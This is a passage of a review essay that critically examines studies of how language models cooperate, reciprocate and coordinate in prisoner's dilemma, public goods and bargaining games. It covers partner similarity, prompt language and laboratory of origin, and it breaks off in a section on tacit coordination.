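Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue in *SODE* that reciprocity depends on the type of training. They say instruction-tuned models comply passively and are easy to exploit, while reasoning models pursue short-term gains. They tested two instruction-tuned models and three reasoning models in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model played 50 games against each of four scripted partners, two generous and two extortionate.

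The partners chose at random, with probabilities that depended on the previous round. This table gives the chance, in per cent, that the stronger version of each type cooperates:

| Previous round | Strong extortion | Strong generosity |
|---|---|---|
| **None (first round)** | 0 | 100 |
| **Both cooperated** | 69.2 | 100 |
| **Only the partner cooperated** | 0 | 18.2 |
| **Only the model cooperated** | 53.8 | 100 |
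| **Both defected** | 0 | 36.4 |

The generous partner always cooperates after the model cooperates, and sometimes even after the model defects. The extortionate partner never cooperates after the model defects, and often defects even after the model has cooperated.

Jung and colleagues use two measures of reciprocity. The first is how much more a model cooperates with generous partners than with extortionate ones:

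Δ = P(cooperate with generous partners) − P(cooperate with extortionate partners)

The other is how far cooperation drops after a betrayal:

ρ = P(cooperate after both cooperated) − P(cooperate after only the model cooperated)

A model that cooperates in 80 per cent of rounds with generous partners and 30 per cent with extortionate ones has a Δ of +0.50. Models that always cooperate and models that always defect both have a Δ of zero.

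| Model | Type | Δ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| **Olmo-3-7B-Think** | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| **Average** | Reasoning | +0.29 | +0.49 |
| **Average** | Instruction-tuned | −0.03 | −0.07 |

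The averages fit the claim, but some individual models do not. Olmo barely distinguishes between partners, and Gemma scores higher than Olmo on both measures. Swapping the two between the groups would make the gap larger. The reasoning average depends on Qwen3 and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, so model family could explain the difference as well as reasoning training. Comparing Olmo 3's Think and Instruct versions would be a fairer test here too.

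Affonso's results also contradict a general split between reasoning and non-reasoning models. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, reciprocates strongly, while the reasoning models GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano hardly react to their partners.

### When giving in pays

Jung and colleagues treat cooperation with an extortionate partner as a weakness, but against these scripts it earns the most points. If a model always cooperates with the strong extortioner, the partner's cooperation rate q settles where

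q = 0.692q + 0.538(1 − q), which gives q ≈ 0.64

The model then earns about 3 × 0.64 = 1.9 points a round, and the partner about 3.7. If the model always defects, the partner never cooperates and both earn 1 point. By retaliating, the model loses almost half its points, and the partner cannot learn from the punishment because it is a script.

The prompt told models to maximise their own total score. A model that knew the scripts and followed this instruction would cooperate with all four partners until the last round, so its Δ would be near zero. A low Δ is therefore not in itself evidence of bad play. A high Δ may be more humanlike, because people retaliate against extortion, and retaliation could raise a model's score against a partner that adapts. Llama's negative Δ does suggest a mistake, because it cooperated less with the generous partners, and cooperating with them would have given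 it 3 points a round.

### A calculation that stops after one round

Qwen3's written reasoning shows one way in which a model can arrive at defection. In the third round of one game, it called the partner's probability of cooperating p and compared the expected payoffs:

cooperate: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

defect: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 4p + 1

Qwen3 defected because defecting has an expected payoff p + 1 points higher than cooperating, where p is the probability that its partner cooperates, and that difference is positive for every possible p. In round 14, for example, it estimated from the record that p was about 0.5, which gave an expected 3 points for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating.

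The arithmetic is correct for a single round, but it leaves out how the model's choice affects the partner's next move. After mutual cooperation, the strong generous partner is certain to cooperate again if the model cooperates, but has only an 18.2 per cent chance of doing so if the model defects. Defecting once and then cooperating yields an expected 5 + 3 × 0.182 ≈ 5.5 points over two rounds, compared with 6 for cooperating twice. Constant defection averages about 2.2 points a round, compared with 3 for constant cooperation.

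The prompt also stated the exact number of rounds. For two rational players, the textbook answer is then to defect in every round, by backward induction, so defecting doesn't prove that a model is short-sighted. But the published examples treat p as fixed instead of using this argument. The argument also fails against these scripts, which ignore the approaching end. Defecting against them increases a model's total score only in round 30, but the models had no way of knowing that their partners were scripts.

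The one-round calculation can't explain most of Qwen3's choices after mutual cooperation. A model that always followed it would never cooperate, but a ρ of +0.93 means Qwen3 cooperated at least 93 per cent of the time after both players had cooperated.

### One sentence about the total score

Jung and colleagues then added a one-sentence reminder that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total. They tried it on only one model of each type:

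| Model | Δ without reminder | Δ with reminder | ρ without reminder | ρ with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | +0.53 | +0.80 | +0.93 | +0.91 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.18 |

The paper's summary compares Qwen3's +0.80 with the +0.29 average for all three reasoning models, which suggests a gain of 0.51, but the gain over Qwen3's own baseline is 0.27. The same kind of comparison makes Llama look worse with the reminder, although it improved slightly on both measures.

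With the reminder, Qwen3 cooperated more reliably with generous partners, but its cooperation with extortionate ones collapsed whether or not it was reminded. The reminder seems to have helped it sustain mutual cooperation rather than made it retaliate more.

This result shows that Qwen3 could reciprocate more than it did by default, but it doesn't explain why the reminder worked. The original prompt already set the highest total score as the goal. The extra sentence may have led Qwen3 to take later rounds into account, or it may have made cooperation look like the expected answer. The results of Liu and colleagues' training on forward-looking reasoning are similarly ambiguous.

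### Reputation

Jung and colleagues tested reputation-based reciprocity in one-round games with strangers. The prompt showed the stranger's recent moves and a score from −5 to +5, with a point added for each cooperation and subtracted for each defection. In half of the trials, they also told the model that its choice would be public and change its own score.

Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, compared with 37 points for instruction-tuned models. Making the choice public raised cooperation by 12 points in reasoning models and 4 points in instruction-tuned models.

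In trials with no information about the stranger, reasoning models cooperated 60 per cent of the time and instruction-tuned models 20 per cent. These trials had only one round, so defection always had the higher expected payoff (4p + 1, against 3p for cooperation, where p is the probability that the stranger cooperates). The result therefore doesn't fit the idea that reasoning models simply maximise short-term gains. However, the set included only 10 such trials out of 1,010, so the difference between the two types of model is uncertain.

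*CoopEval* lets reputations develop over several rounds with changing partners. On its scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), models averaged 0.59 when they kept the same partner, 0.32 when partners changed but their records were visible, and 0.07 in a single round. Models defected in 80 to 100 per cent of cases against a partner who had just defected. They also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with a newcomer with no record.

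A simple record can also mislead, because it doesn't distinguish a player who exploited a cooperator from one who punished a defector. *CoopEval* therefore also tried showing how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. The average fell to 0.23, although in theory this information should help. The drop is small given the uncertainty of about 0.1 in each figure.

### Forgiving partners in a group

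In their last experiment, Jung and colleagues formed groups of five copies of one model. Every pair played ten rounds per episode, and no copy could recognise a partner from an earlier episode. In some groups, the researchers prompted two copies to be "resilient cooperators", who forgive defections and do not exploit the final rounds.

The presence of these two raised the other three copies' cooperation rate by 14.2 percentage points in Qwen3, 11.8 in DeepSeek's model and 0.9 in Olmo, but lowered it by 8.9 in Gemma and 11.5 in Llama.

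Jung and colleagues interpret the increases as a spillover from the resilient cooperators. But half of each ordinary copy's partners were now resilient cooperators, so a copy that reciprocates would cooperate more with them even if it treated everyone else as before. Results for pairs made up only of ordinary copies would show whether there was a wider effect. Passive compliance does not easily explain why Gemma and Llama defected more when their partners were more forgiving.

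### When a partner is similar

A model's knowledge of its partner's identity can matter even before the partner acts. Suppose two exact copies of a model play one round of the prisoner's dilemma and are bound to choose alike. They can only both cooperate or both defect, and they do better if they cooperate.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a player has good reason to cooperate because its partner is a copy of itself. Under evidential decision theory it does, because its choice is evidence of what the copy will do. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter. Since neither player can influence the other's simultaneous choice, each should defect even against a copy.

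Exact copies with identical instructions are a special case. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that full access to another agent's code or weights is often unrealistic, so partial information about how similar the agents are is more relevant in practice.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested the effect of partial information about another agent's similarity in August 2026. Nine models played a single round of a game after reading that the other agent's decision-making was X per cent similar to theirs. They also read that the other agent saw the same figure and that each was independently trying to maximise its own points. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

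Many models treated the score as the probability s that the partner would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. The expected payoffs are then

cooperate: 2s + 0(1 − s) = 2s

defect: 1s + 1(1 − s) = 1

so cooperation pays when s is above 0.5. Unlike in Qwen3's calculation, the partner's probability of cooperating now depends on the model's own choice.

Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected against a partner described as 0 per cent similar to them and always cooperated at 100 per cent. They reached full cooperation at similarity scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 per cent of trials when the similarity score was 80 per cent, then fell to zero at higher scores. The older GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. Each rate comes from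 only ten trials, so small differences mean little.

Further tests support the idea that models were calculating their own gains. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 points lowers the threshold to 20 per cent, and the models that responded to similarity started cooperating at much lower similarity scores. At its highest reasoning setting, Gemini switched abruptly from defection to cooperation at around 50 per cent. An AI judge found that the models nearly always considered their own payoff in their written reasoning, and rarely the group's. Reasoning about one's own payoff can therefore lead to cooperation as well as free riding.

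The models were much less sensitive to where the score came from. Gemini and Claude responded to it even when the prompt said it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but sometimes cooperated when the random sequences matched completely. Someone could therefore exploit models like these by inventing a similarity score.

Models also overestimated their similarity to one another. On very difficult exam questions, different models often gave different answers. When the similarity score was based on how often their answers matched, the models earned an average of 1.02 points, close to the 1 point for mutual defection. When they judged their similarity themselves, after reading each other's answers and reasoning, the average rose to 1.62. Overestimating their similarity made them better off as a group, but a partner that defected anyway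 could exploit them.

### When a model thinks it is playing itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether a partner's name alone can change a model's behaviour. In their 20-round public goods game, two players each received 10 points a round and got back 0.8 points for every point either of them contributed. The prompt described the partner either as another AI agent or by the model's own name. In the first two studies, the model's own name was false, because GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3-235B.

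The prompts could also tell models to prioritise the common good or their own payoff. The table shows how the average contribution changed when a model believed that it was playing itself:

| Model | Common good, study 1 | Own payoff, study 1 | Common good, study 2 | Own payoff, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
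| **Llama 4 Maverick** | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

When players in the first study believed their partner was a copy of themselves, selfish players became more generous and public-spirited players became less generous. This may be because the models expected a copy to share their goals or abilities, but they seldom mentioned this in their reasoning.

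The second study produced much smaller changes, and their direction was no longer consistent for selfish players. For this study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped reminding models of the partner's name each round, and stopped asking for reasoning. Since they did all three at once, it is unclear which mattered.

A third study used four real copies of each model. Naming the partners raised contributions by up to 2.5 points for a public-spirited Claude and a selfish Qwen3, but lowered them for a selfish Llama. None of the studies named a different model as the partner, so the effect might come from seeing any model's name, not just the model's own.

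Za, Panos and Čuhel separate identity from similarity more directly in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. Across seven frontier models, models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices did. Apparent loyalty to a copy may therefore be a prediction that the partner will make the same choice.

Models may also infer similarity from a partner's conduct. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk et al., 2026) reports that agents that planned ahead in simple social dilemmas consistently settled into stable cooperation. In the paper's theory, an agent is uncertain how it makes decisions and learns this partly by observing itself. If its partner seems to behave similarly, the agent's own decision to cooperate gives it a reason to expect the partner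 to cooperate too. A record of past rounds would then influence cooperation by showing both whether the partner deserves it and whether the partner thinks like the agent.

Similarity is also associated with better joint results when the models aren't told about it. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, fed the same texts to 23 open models and measured how similar their internal activity was. The researchers then had all 276 possible pairs, including two copies of the same model, play four games that they class as cooperative. More similar pairs did better, even after adjusting for differences in size and performance.

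Only one of those games, a public goods game, is a social dilemma. The others mainly reward anticipating the partner. In one, a model guesses a secret word from a one-word clue, and the most similar pairs made about 66 per cent more correct guesses than the least similar. Similar models may be better at anticipating each other without being any more likely to give something up. The results are also correlations. Models from the same family tend to be more alike internally, so shared training data could explain both the similarity and the better results.

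## Bilingual corpora, the language of the conversation and the laboratory of origin

Models also differ in the languages they were trained on. One corpus may be almost entirely English, while another is mostly English and Chinese. A user can prompt either model in English, Chinese or a third language. The laboratory that built a model chose both its corpus and the rest of its training recipe. It is easy to confuse the effects of training language, prompt language and laboratory. For example, a researcher might treat a result from Chinese prompts as evidence about Chinese training data, or a result from a Chinese company's model as evidence about both Chinese prompts and Chinese training data.

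### Isolating the corpus

To find out how a bilingual corpus affects cooperation, researchers would have to train several models with the same architecture, size and number of training tokens, changing only the mix of languages. One model's training text might be 90 per cent English and 10 per cent Chinese, another's half and half, and a third's 10 per cent English and 90 per cent Chinese. All the models would get the same post-training, then play the same games in both languages against copies of themselves and one another.

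None of the studies reported here does this. The matched Greek and English models in *Does the Mixer Matter?* show that such training is feasible on a small scale, but those models only had to predict text.

Even this experiment would need two further controls. Chinese websites cover different subjects from English ones, so changing the share of each language also changes the content, unless the researchers train on translations of the same documents. A model that has seen little Chinese may also make odd choices in Chinese because it misunderstands the rules. De Melo and colleagues' harmony game, in which cooperating always gives the higher payoff, could help detect such mistakes.

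Comparing existing models is a poor substitute, because developers disclose so little about their training data. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2026) collects what the makers of five Chinese model lines have published about their pretraining languages. InternLM2's developers report that English and Chinese web pages make up 86 per cent of their total. The Yi models learned from English and Chinese, and Qwen2's corpus has "a significant portion" in those two languages. DeepSeek mentions coverage beyond English and Chinese, and Baichuan2's languages are unclear. None of these descriptions gives separate shares for English and Chinese, so researchers can't rank the models by how much Chinese they learned from.

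The language of the prompt is much easier to vary, since the weights stay the same. Most of the evidence is therefore about prompts.

### One prisoner's dilemma in five languages

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play against copies of themselves in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The prompt described a police interrogation with penalties to minimise. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received 0 and the other received 10. The players knew the game would last ten rounds.

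Each copy also read one line stating that it was either cooperative or selfish. Han and colleagues combined the five models and five languages with four pairings of these personas and ten payoff scales, and ran every combination ten times, which makes 10,000 pairs. These are the cooperation rates in per cent at the original payoffs, with 40 pairs per cell:

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
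|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 44 | 37 | 26 | 69 | 51 |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 86 | 55 | 50 | 49 | 47 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 74 | 78 | 81 | 70 | 83 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 42 | 37 | 45 | 43 | 40 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 88 | 80 | 99 | 54 | 84 |
| **Average** | 67 | 57 | 60 | 57 | 61 |

Claude cooperated most in Chinese and least in Vietnamese, and Grok did the opposite. The languages' averages across models differ by only 10 points because such effects partly cancel out. Across all payoff scales, language effects shared by all models accounted for 1.5 per cent of the variation in cooperation rates, and language effects that differed between models accounted for 17.0 per cent.

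This is evidence against a simple cultural explanation. If Vietnamese text taught models a general norm about cooperation, prompts in Vietnamese should push most models the same way. But developers may have used different Vietnamese text or post-trained their models differently in that language.

Qwen3's cooperation rate hardly depends on the language and is almost identical in English and Chinese. Across the whole experiment, it cooperated in 7 per cent of choices when told it was cooperative and in 80 per cent when told it was selfish. Han and colleagues suggest that the interrogation story is ambiguous, since a "cooperative" prisoner might be one who cooperates with the police. The overall rate falls near the middle because it averages these extremes. Language effects within each persona could cancel out in that average, so the similarity between English and Chinese may not be a result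 of Qwen3's bilingual training.

The translations also differ in meaning. The Chinese and Arabic prompts list penalties but then tell the player to maximise its reward, so a model might reasonably aim for the highest number. The English, French and Vietnamese prompts don't have this flaw, so it doesn't explain why Claude and Grok respond to Vietnamese in opposite ways, but it could explain the reversal in Chinese.

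Which language produces more cooperation can depend on the units used for the penalties. Multiplying every penalty by the same positive number leaves the incentives unchanged, yet it changed how the models played. With penalties a hundredth of their original size, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 75 per cent of choices in French and 45 per cent in English. At the original size, the rates were 55 per cent in French and 86 per cent in English. Grok's cooperation in English rose from 14 per cent at the smallest scale to 100 per cent at the largest. English was the language most sensitive to scale in four of the five models, so an English-only test isn't a stable baseline.

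### Public goods in English and Vietnamese

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) compared English and Vietnamese in a public goods game played by three copies of one model. In each of ten rounds, a player either contributed 10 points or kept them, and the pool grew by a factor of 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. Contributing therefore left a player 6.3 points worse off than keeping the points at the lowest factor, and 0.3 points worse off at the highest.

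Players with a selfish persona contributed at most about 2 per cent of the time in either language. Those with a cooperative persona contributed more often in English than in Vietnamese, by up to 29 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap and Claude 3.5 Haiku a moderate one, while Mistral Large contributed almost equally in both languages. Contributions also fell faster in Vietnamese during the early rounds. A small difference in the first choices could have grown, as in other self-play experiments.

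The averages come from only six to ten runs per condition. Mistral's stability also did not extend to another game. In a prisoner's dilemma from the same paper, pairs of cooperative Mistral players tended strongly to defect in Vietnamese, as did pairs of GPT-4o players.

Huynh and colleagues also classified play in the prisoner's dilemma by strategy, but the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other. The main text reports the most unconditional defection in Arabic and Vietnamese. The appendix reports the most unconditional defection in English and the most unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese. The paper offers a cultural explanation for both versions, so neither version is good evidence that models absorb a culture's norms along with its language.

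### When the players can talk

If language affects how models choose, it might matter more when they also write to each other. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. Pairs of models played with or without exchanging a message before each choice.

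One game was the prisoner's dilemma. The other was the battle of the sexes, a coordination game in which the players want to match but prefer different options. Matching on one option pays 10 to the first player and 7 to the second, matching on the other pays 7 and 10, and a mismatch pays nothing. The table shows how messages affected the players' results:

| Model and game | English | Arabic | Vietnamese |
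|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 4 Maverick, prisoner's dilemma** | Mostly better | Better | Worse |
| **Llama 4 Maverick, battle of the sexes** | Often slightly worse | Often slightly worse | Better or equal |
| **GPT-4o, prisoner's dilemma** | Slightly worse | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |

For Llama, talking has the opposite effect in Vietnamese from its effect in the other two languages, and the direction of these effects also switches between the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the effect on GPT-4o does not depend on language in this way. In the battle of the sexes, GPT-4o's coordination improved more over ten rounds when it could not send messages.

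Llama did better on average in the prisoner's dilemma in Vietnamese than in English or Arabic, even though messages made its Vietnamese results worse. Messages may therefore have had less room to improve the results in Vietnamese. Buscemi and colleagues ran each configuration only ten times, and the intervals are wide, especially in the coordination game, so the smaller reversals could be noise.

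### Bargaining in Indian languages

Translating a whole prompt changes the language of both the instructions and the conversation. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only the language of the conversation. They kept the rules in English and added a short instruction to speak and bargain only in Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati. According to an automatic check, the agents followed this instruction in about 90 to 98 per cent of turns.

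Unlike the experiments with copies, this study always paired two different models, drawn from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models played 4,320 bargaining games of three kinds. In the ultimatum game, one agent proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The other two games were a sale, with 20 points of possible gain to divide between buyer and seller, and an exchange of resources.

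| Measure | English | Hindi | Punjabi | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ultimatum game, offers accepted (%)** | 93.1 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 84.4 |
| **Ultimatum game, first offer** | 43.3 | 45.1 | 38.0 | 43.2 |
| **Sale, deals reached (%)** | 97.1 | 100 | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| **Sale, seller's gain** | 7.1 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| **Exchange, items traded** | 16.1 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.8 |

The models accepted offers significantly less often in Punjabi and Gujarati than in English. Lower first offers might explain the drop in Punjabi, but first offers in Gujarati were the same as in English. In the sale, the division of the gain did not differ significantly between languages.

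The agents traded more items in all three Indian languages, which Sinha and colleagues interpret as richer exploration in a cooperative setting. But the two agents' holdings add up to 60 in every language, so the extra trades did not increase the total and are weak evidence of greater cooperation.

The English baseline also had no added instruction about language, while the other conditions told agents to bargain and to "negotiate accordingly", which might have encouraged them to hold out. Consistent with this, ultimatum games lasted longer in all three Indian languages. Sinha and colleagues tried rephrasing the instruction and writing it in the target language, but acceptance in Punjabi and Gujarati stayed lower. A baseline that tells agents to speak and bargain only in English would be a better control.

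### Korean buyers and sellers

*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026) found a much larger difference between English and Korean. Two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash negotiated the price of 12 items from online classified ads. Each copy had a private target price, and they could exchange offers for up to 16 turns. In half the negotiations, the seller urgently needed cash. The buyer was cooperative, neutral or headstrong.

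The researchers attempted 432 negotiations and could use 430. These are the shares that ended in agreement:

| Buyer | English (%) | Korean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| **Neutral** | 25.0 | 73.6 |
| **Headstrong** | 34.0 | 59.7 |
| **All buyers** | 52.5 | 77.3 |

The overall gap is 24.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 15.7 to 34.7. It comes entirely from the neutral and headstrong buyers, because the cooperative ones almost always reached a deal.

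Buyers opened with nearly the same offers in both languages, but Korean-speaking sellers later conceded more than English-speaking sellers, by 35 per cent of the distance between the two target prices. Korean-speaking buyers conceded 9 per cent less than English-speaking buyers. The higher agreement rate therefore came from sellers conceding more, not from both sides doing so. Agreed prices were also much closer to the buyer's target in Korean, but this comparison covers only the negotiations that ended in a deal, and language affected which ones did.

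English-speaking neutral buyers were unusually quick to leave. When the seller was not in a hurry, only 11.1 per cent of their negotiations succeeded. In 28 of the 32 failures, the buyer walked away after treating its private target as a firm limit. Eom and Khandwekar translated everything, including the targets and personas, and they warn that a translated instruction may sound stronger or weaker than the original. If "target" sounds less binding in Korean, part of the gap would come from that word rather than from negotiating in Korean.

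An AI judge found that Korean-speaking sellers softened refusals and counteroffers in 11.7 per cent of cases, compared with 3.6 per cent in English. The softening could have helped the parties reach agreement, or it could simply be how polite Korean is written. The experiment did not vary politeness separately from language.

In a repetition with Qwen3.7 Flash, agreement was again higher in Korean, by 13.9 points. But the interval runs from 0 to 28.7 points, and the agents used English in 12 of the negotiations that should have been in Korean.

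### Where the language effects agree

No language consistently produces more cooperation. Three of these studies include Vietnamese. In the prisoner's dilemma with its original payoffs, switching from English to Vietnamese lowered cooperation by 36 points in GPT-5.4 Nano and 18 in Claude Haiku 4.5, but raised it by 11 in Grok. Llama 4 Maverick also did better in Vietnamese.

The effect of Vietnamese may be consistent within laboratories. The two older models that contributed less in Vietnamese in the public goods game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, come from the same developers as the two newer models that cooperated less in Vietnamese. The cause could be something a developer's models share, such as its Vietnamese data or its post-training. With only two developers and two models from each, it could also be a coincidence.

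The studies agree more closely on when language matters. Selfish players in the public goods game gave almost nothing in either language, and cooperative buyers nearly always made a deal in both English and Korean. Results differed between languages when the persona left the outcome more open. A company that tests its agents only with strongly worded personas could therefore miss a language effect that appears under ordinary instructions.

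In all of these experiments, both players used the same language, so we can't tell from the results which side caused a difference, or what happens when an agent instructed in Korean deals with one instructed in English. To find out, Eom and Khandwekar propose pairing a Korean-speaking buyer with an English-speaking seller, and the reverse.

### Four Chinese laboratories in an evolutionary simulation

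A laboratory's name stands for many training choices. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked whether Chinese models form a group worth comparing with Western ones. The study covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1.

For each style of prompt, every model described 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of playing it live, and GPT-5.4 Mini turned the descriptions into programs. Using one model to write all the code keeps differences in programming skill from being mistaken for differences in cooperation, which could happen in earlier studies of this kind because each provider's own model wrote the code.

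The programs from each model then played one another for 1,000 rounds per match, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Their average payoffs determined how well each type did in a Moran process, a simple model of natural selection in a population of fixed size. This population had 12 agents, four of each type. In the standard version, each step selects one agent to reproduce, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces an agent chosen at random. The chance that the next agent to reproduce is aggressive is

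n_A f_A / (n_A f_A + n_C f_C + n_N f_N)

where n is the number of agents of each type, f is their average payoff, and A, C and N stand for aggressive, cooperative and neutral. No new types appear, so one type eventually takes over the whole population. If all three earned the same, each would win a third of the time.

With Qwen's strategies, aggressive agents earn about 1.00 point a round at the start and cooperative ones about 2.27. If neutral agents earn as much as cooperative ones, the chance is

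4 × 1.00 / (4 × 1.00 + 4 × 2.27 + 4 × 2.27) ≈ 0.18

For DeepSeek, the payoffs are about 1.90 and 2.51, which gives a chance of 0.27. The disadvantage compounds over many steps. When Zúñiga Bolívar ran each simulation 500 times, aggressive agents took over in 1 per cent of runs for Qwen and 9 per cent for DeepSeek.

The table shows these aggressive outcomes for three styles of prompt. The direct prompt described the game openly, the refined prompt had the model criticise and rewrite its own strategies, and the third presented the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. The two columns after the model's name show how the aggressive strategies from the direct prompt fared against cooperative ones.

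| Model | Cooperation by aggressive strategies (%) | Their payoff | Aggressive outcomes, direct (%) | Refined (%) | Real situation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-Max** | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 12 | 14 |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 29 | 1.88 | 2 | 13 | 18 |
| **GLM-5.1** | 32 | 1.84 | 8 | 23 | 21 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 28 | 2.10 | 9 | 16 | 13 |

A model's results can look more cooperative because the aggressive strategies it writes are more ruthless, so a low figure doesn't mean that the model is peaceful. Qwen's aggressive strategies never cooperated, so the other strategies retaliated and the aggressors earned little. DeepSeek's cooperated some of the time and earned twice as much.

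Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the laboratory, rather than the country, determines a model's disposition to cooperate. With the direct prompt, four of the six differences between laboratories were statistically significant. But each model's 500 runs all used the same 75 strategies, so the test does not account for how much the strategies would change if the model wrote them again. Within each type, Qwen's 25 strategies all had the same cooperation rate.

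The ranking of the laboratories also depends on the prompt. DeepSeek had the highest number of aggressive outcomes with the direct prompt and the lowest with the real-situation prompt. Qwen's figure varied by 13 points between prompts, more than the 8 points that separated the laboratories under the direct prompt. Random errors had an even larger effect. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, aggressive agents took over in 28 to 44 per cent of runs with the direct prompt.

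As a check on the converter, DeepSeek V4 recoded 8 of every 75 strategies. The order of the laboratories under the direct prompt stayed the same, but DeepSeek's aggressive outcomes rose from 9 to 13 per cent. That is a noticeable change from recoding about a tenth of the programs, and recoding all of them would be a stronger test.

The Chinese models average 5.0 per cent aggressive outcomes with the direct prompt, the same as four Western models from earlier work. This match is largely a coincidence, because three of the Western models had 2 per cent each while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 14, and their strategies had gone through different converters. The wide variation within both groups is more informative, because it makes a country's average a poor guide to any one of its models.

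All the prompts were in English, and each model's strategies were paired only with strategies from the same model, so the experiment provides no evidence about prompts in Chinese or about how a Chinese model would treat a Western one.

### Why country is a poor stand-in for corpus

Models from different countries may have learned much the same things. Wang and colleagues compared six Chinese and four Western open models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 21 languages and language variants. They measured, among other things, reading comprehension and how well a model predicts a text in one language compared with the English version. The two groups' average scores across languages had a correlation of 0.93.

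The exception was Mandarin, in which the Chinese models did better. They were also good at French and German, but sometimes failed to identify Kazakh and Uyghur, which minorities in China speak. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers everywhere are aiming for the same international benchmarks and sharing training resources.

Language ability is only an indirect sign of what a corpus contains. Two groups could be good at the same languages because those languages have the most text online, even if their corpora differed in other ways. The Mandarin exception also means that a large share of Chinese text could affect cooperation. But the label "Chinese model" covers very different cases. One of the six in the comparison was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose base model Meta pretrained.

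A model's country of origin did not reliably predict how well it simulated public opinion either. In *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer survey questions as particular Americans or Chinese people would. On most topics, DeepSeek-V3 was about as accurate as GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Qwen2.5. Prompts in Chinese did not consistently improve the simulation of Chinese respondents.

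The two Chinese models differed widely on one question in the Chinese survey, whether rich people deserve better medical care. Qwen2.5 matched the answers of 54 per cent of respondents and DeepSeek-V3 matched 36 per cent. For respondents with low incomes, Qwen's accuracy was 55 per cent, while DeepSeek's was 14, close to GPT-4o's 12 and Llama's 11. But Qwen gave the same answer for 99.9 per cent of the low-income respondents, so its higher score is not evidence that it modelled their views better.

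## Coordination between different models

Copies of one model can often coordinate because they make the same choices. Models with different training can't coordinate this way. Even when they have the same goal, they may tend to use different words, read coordinates in a different order or each wait for the other to move first.

### Matching without communication

Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Random choices would match about once in a hundred attempts, but people often pick 1, 50 or 100 because those numbers stand out. Game theorists call such choices focal points.

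*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models have focal points too. The researchers gave more than 20 models the questions from an earlier experiment with people, 14 used in Amsterdam and 14 in Nottingham. Each question offered a short list of options and came in three forms. Players either picked any option, guessed what a partner had picked, or tried to match a partner's choice. The researchers ran each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

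They measured agreement by the probability that two randomly drawn answers match:

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

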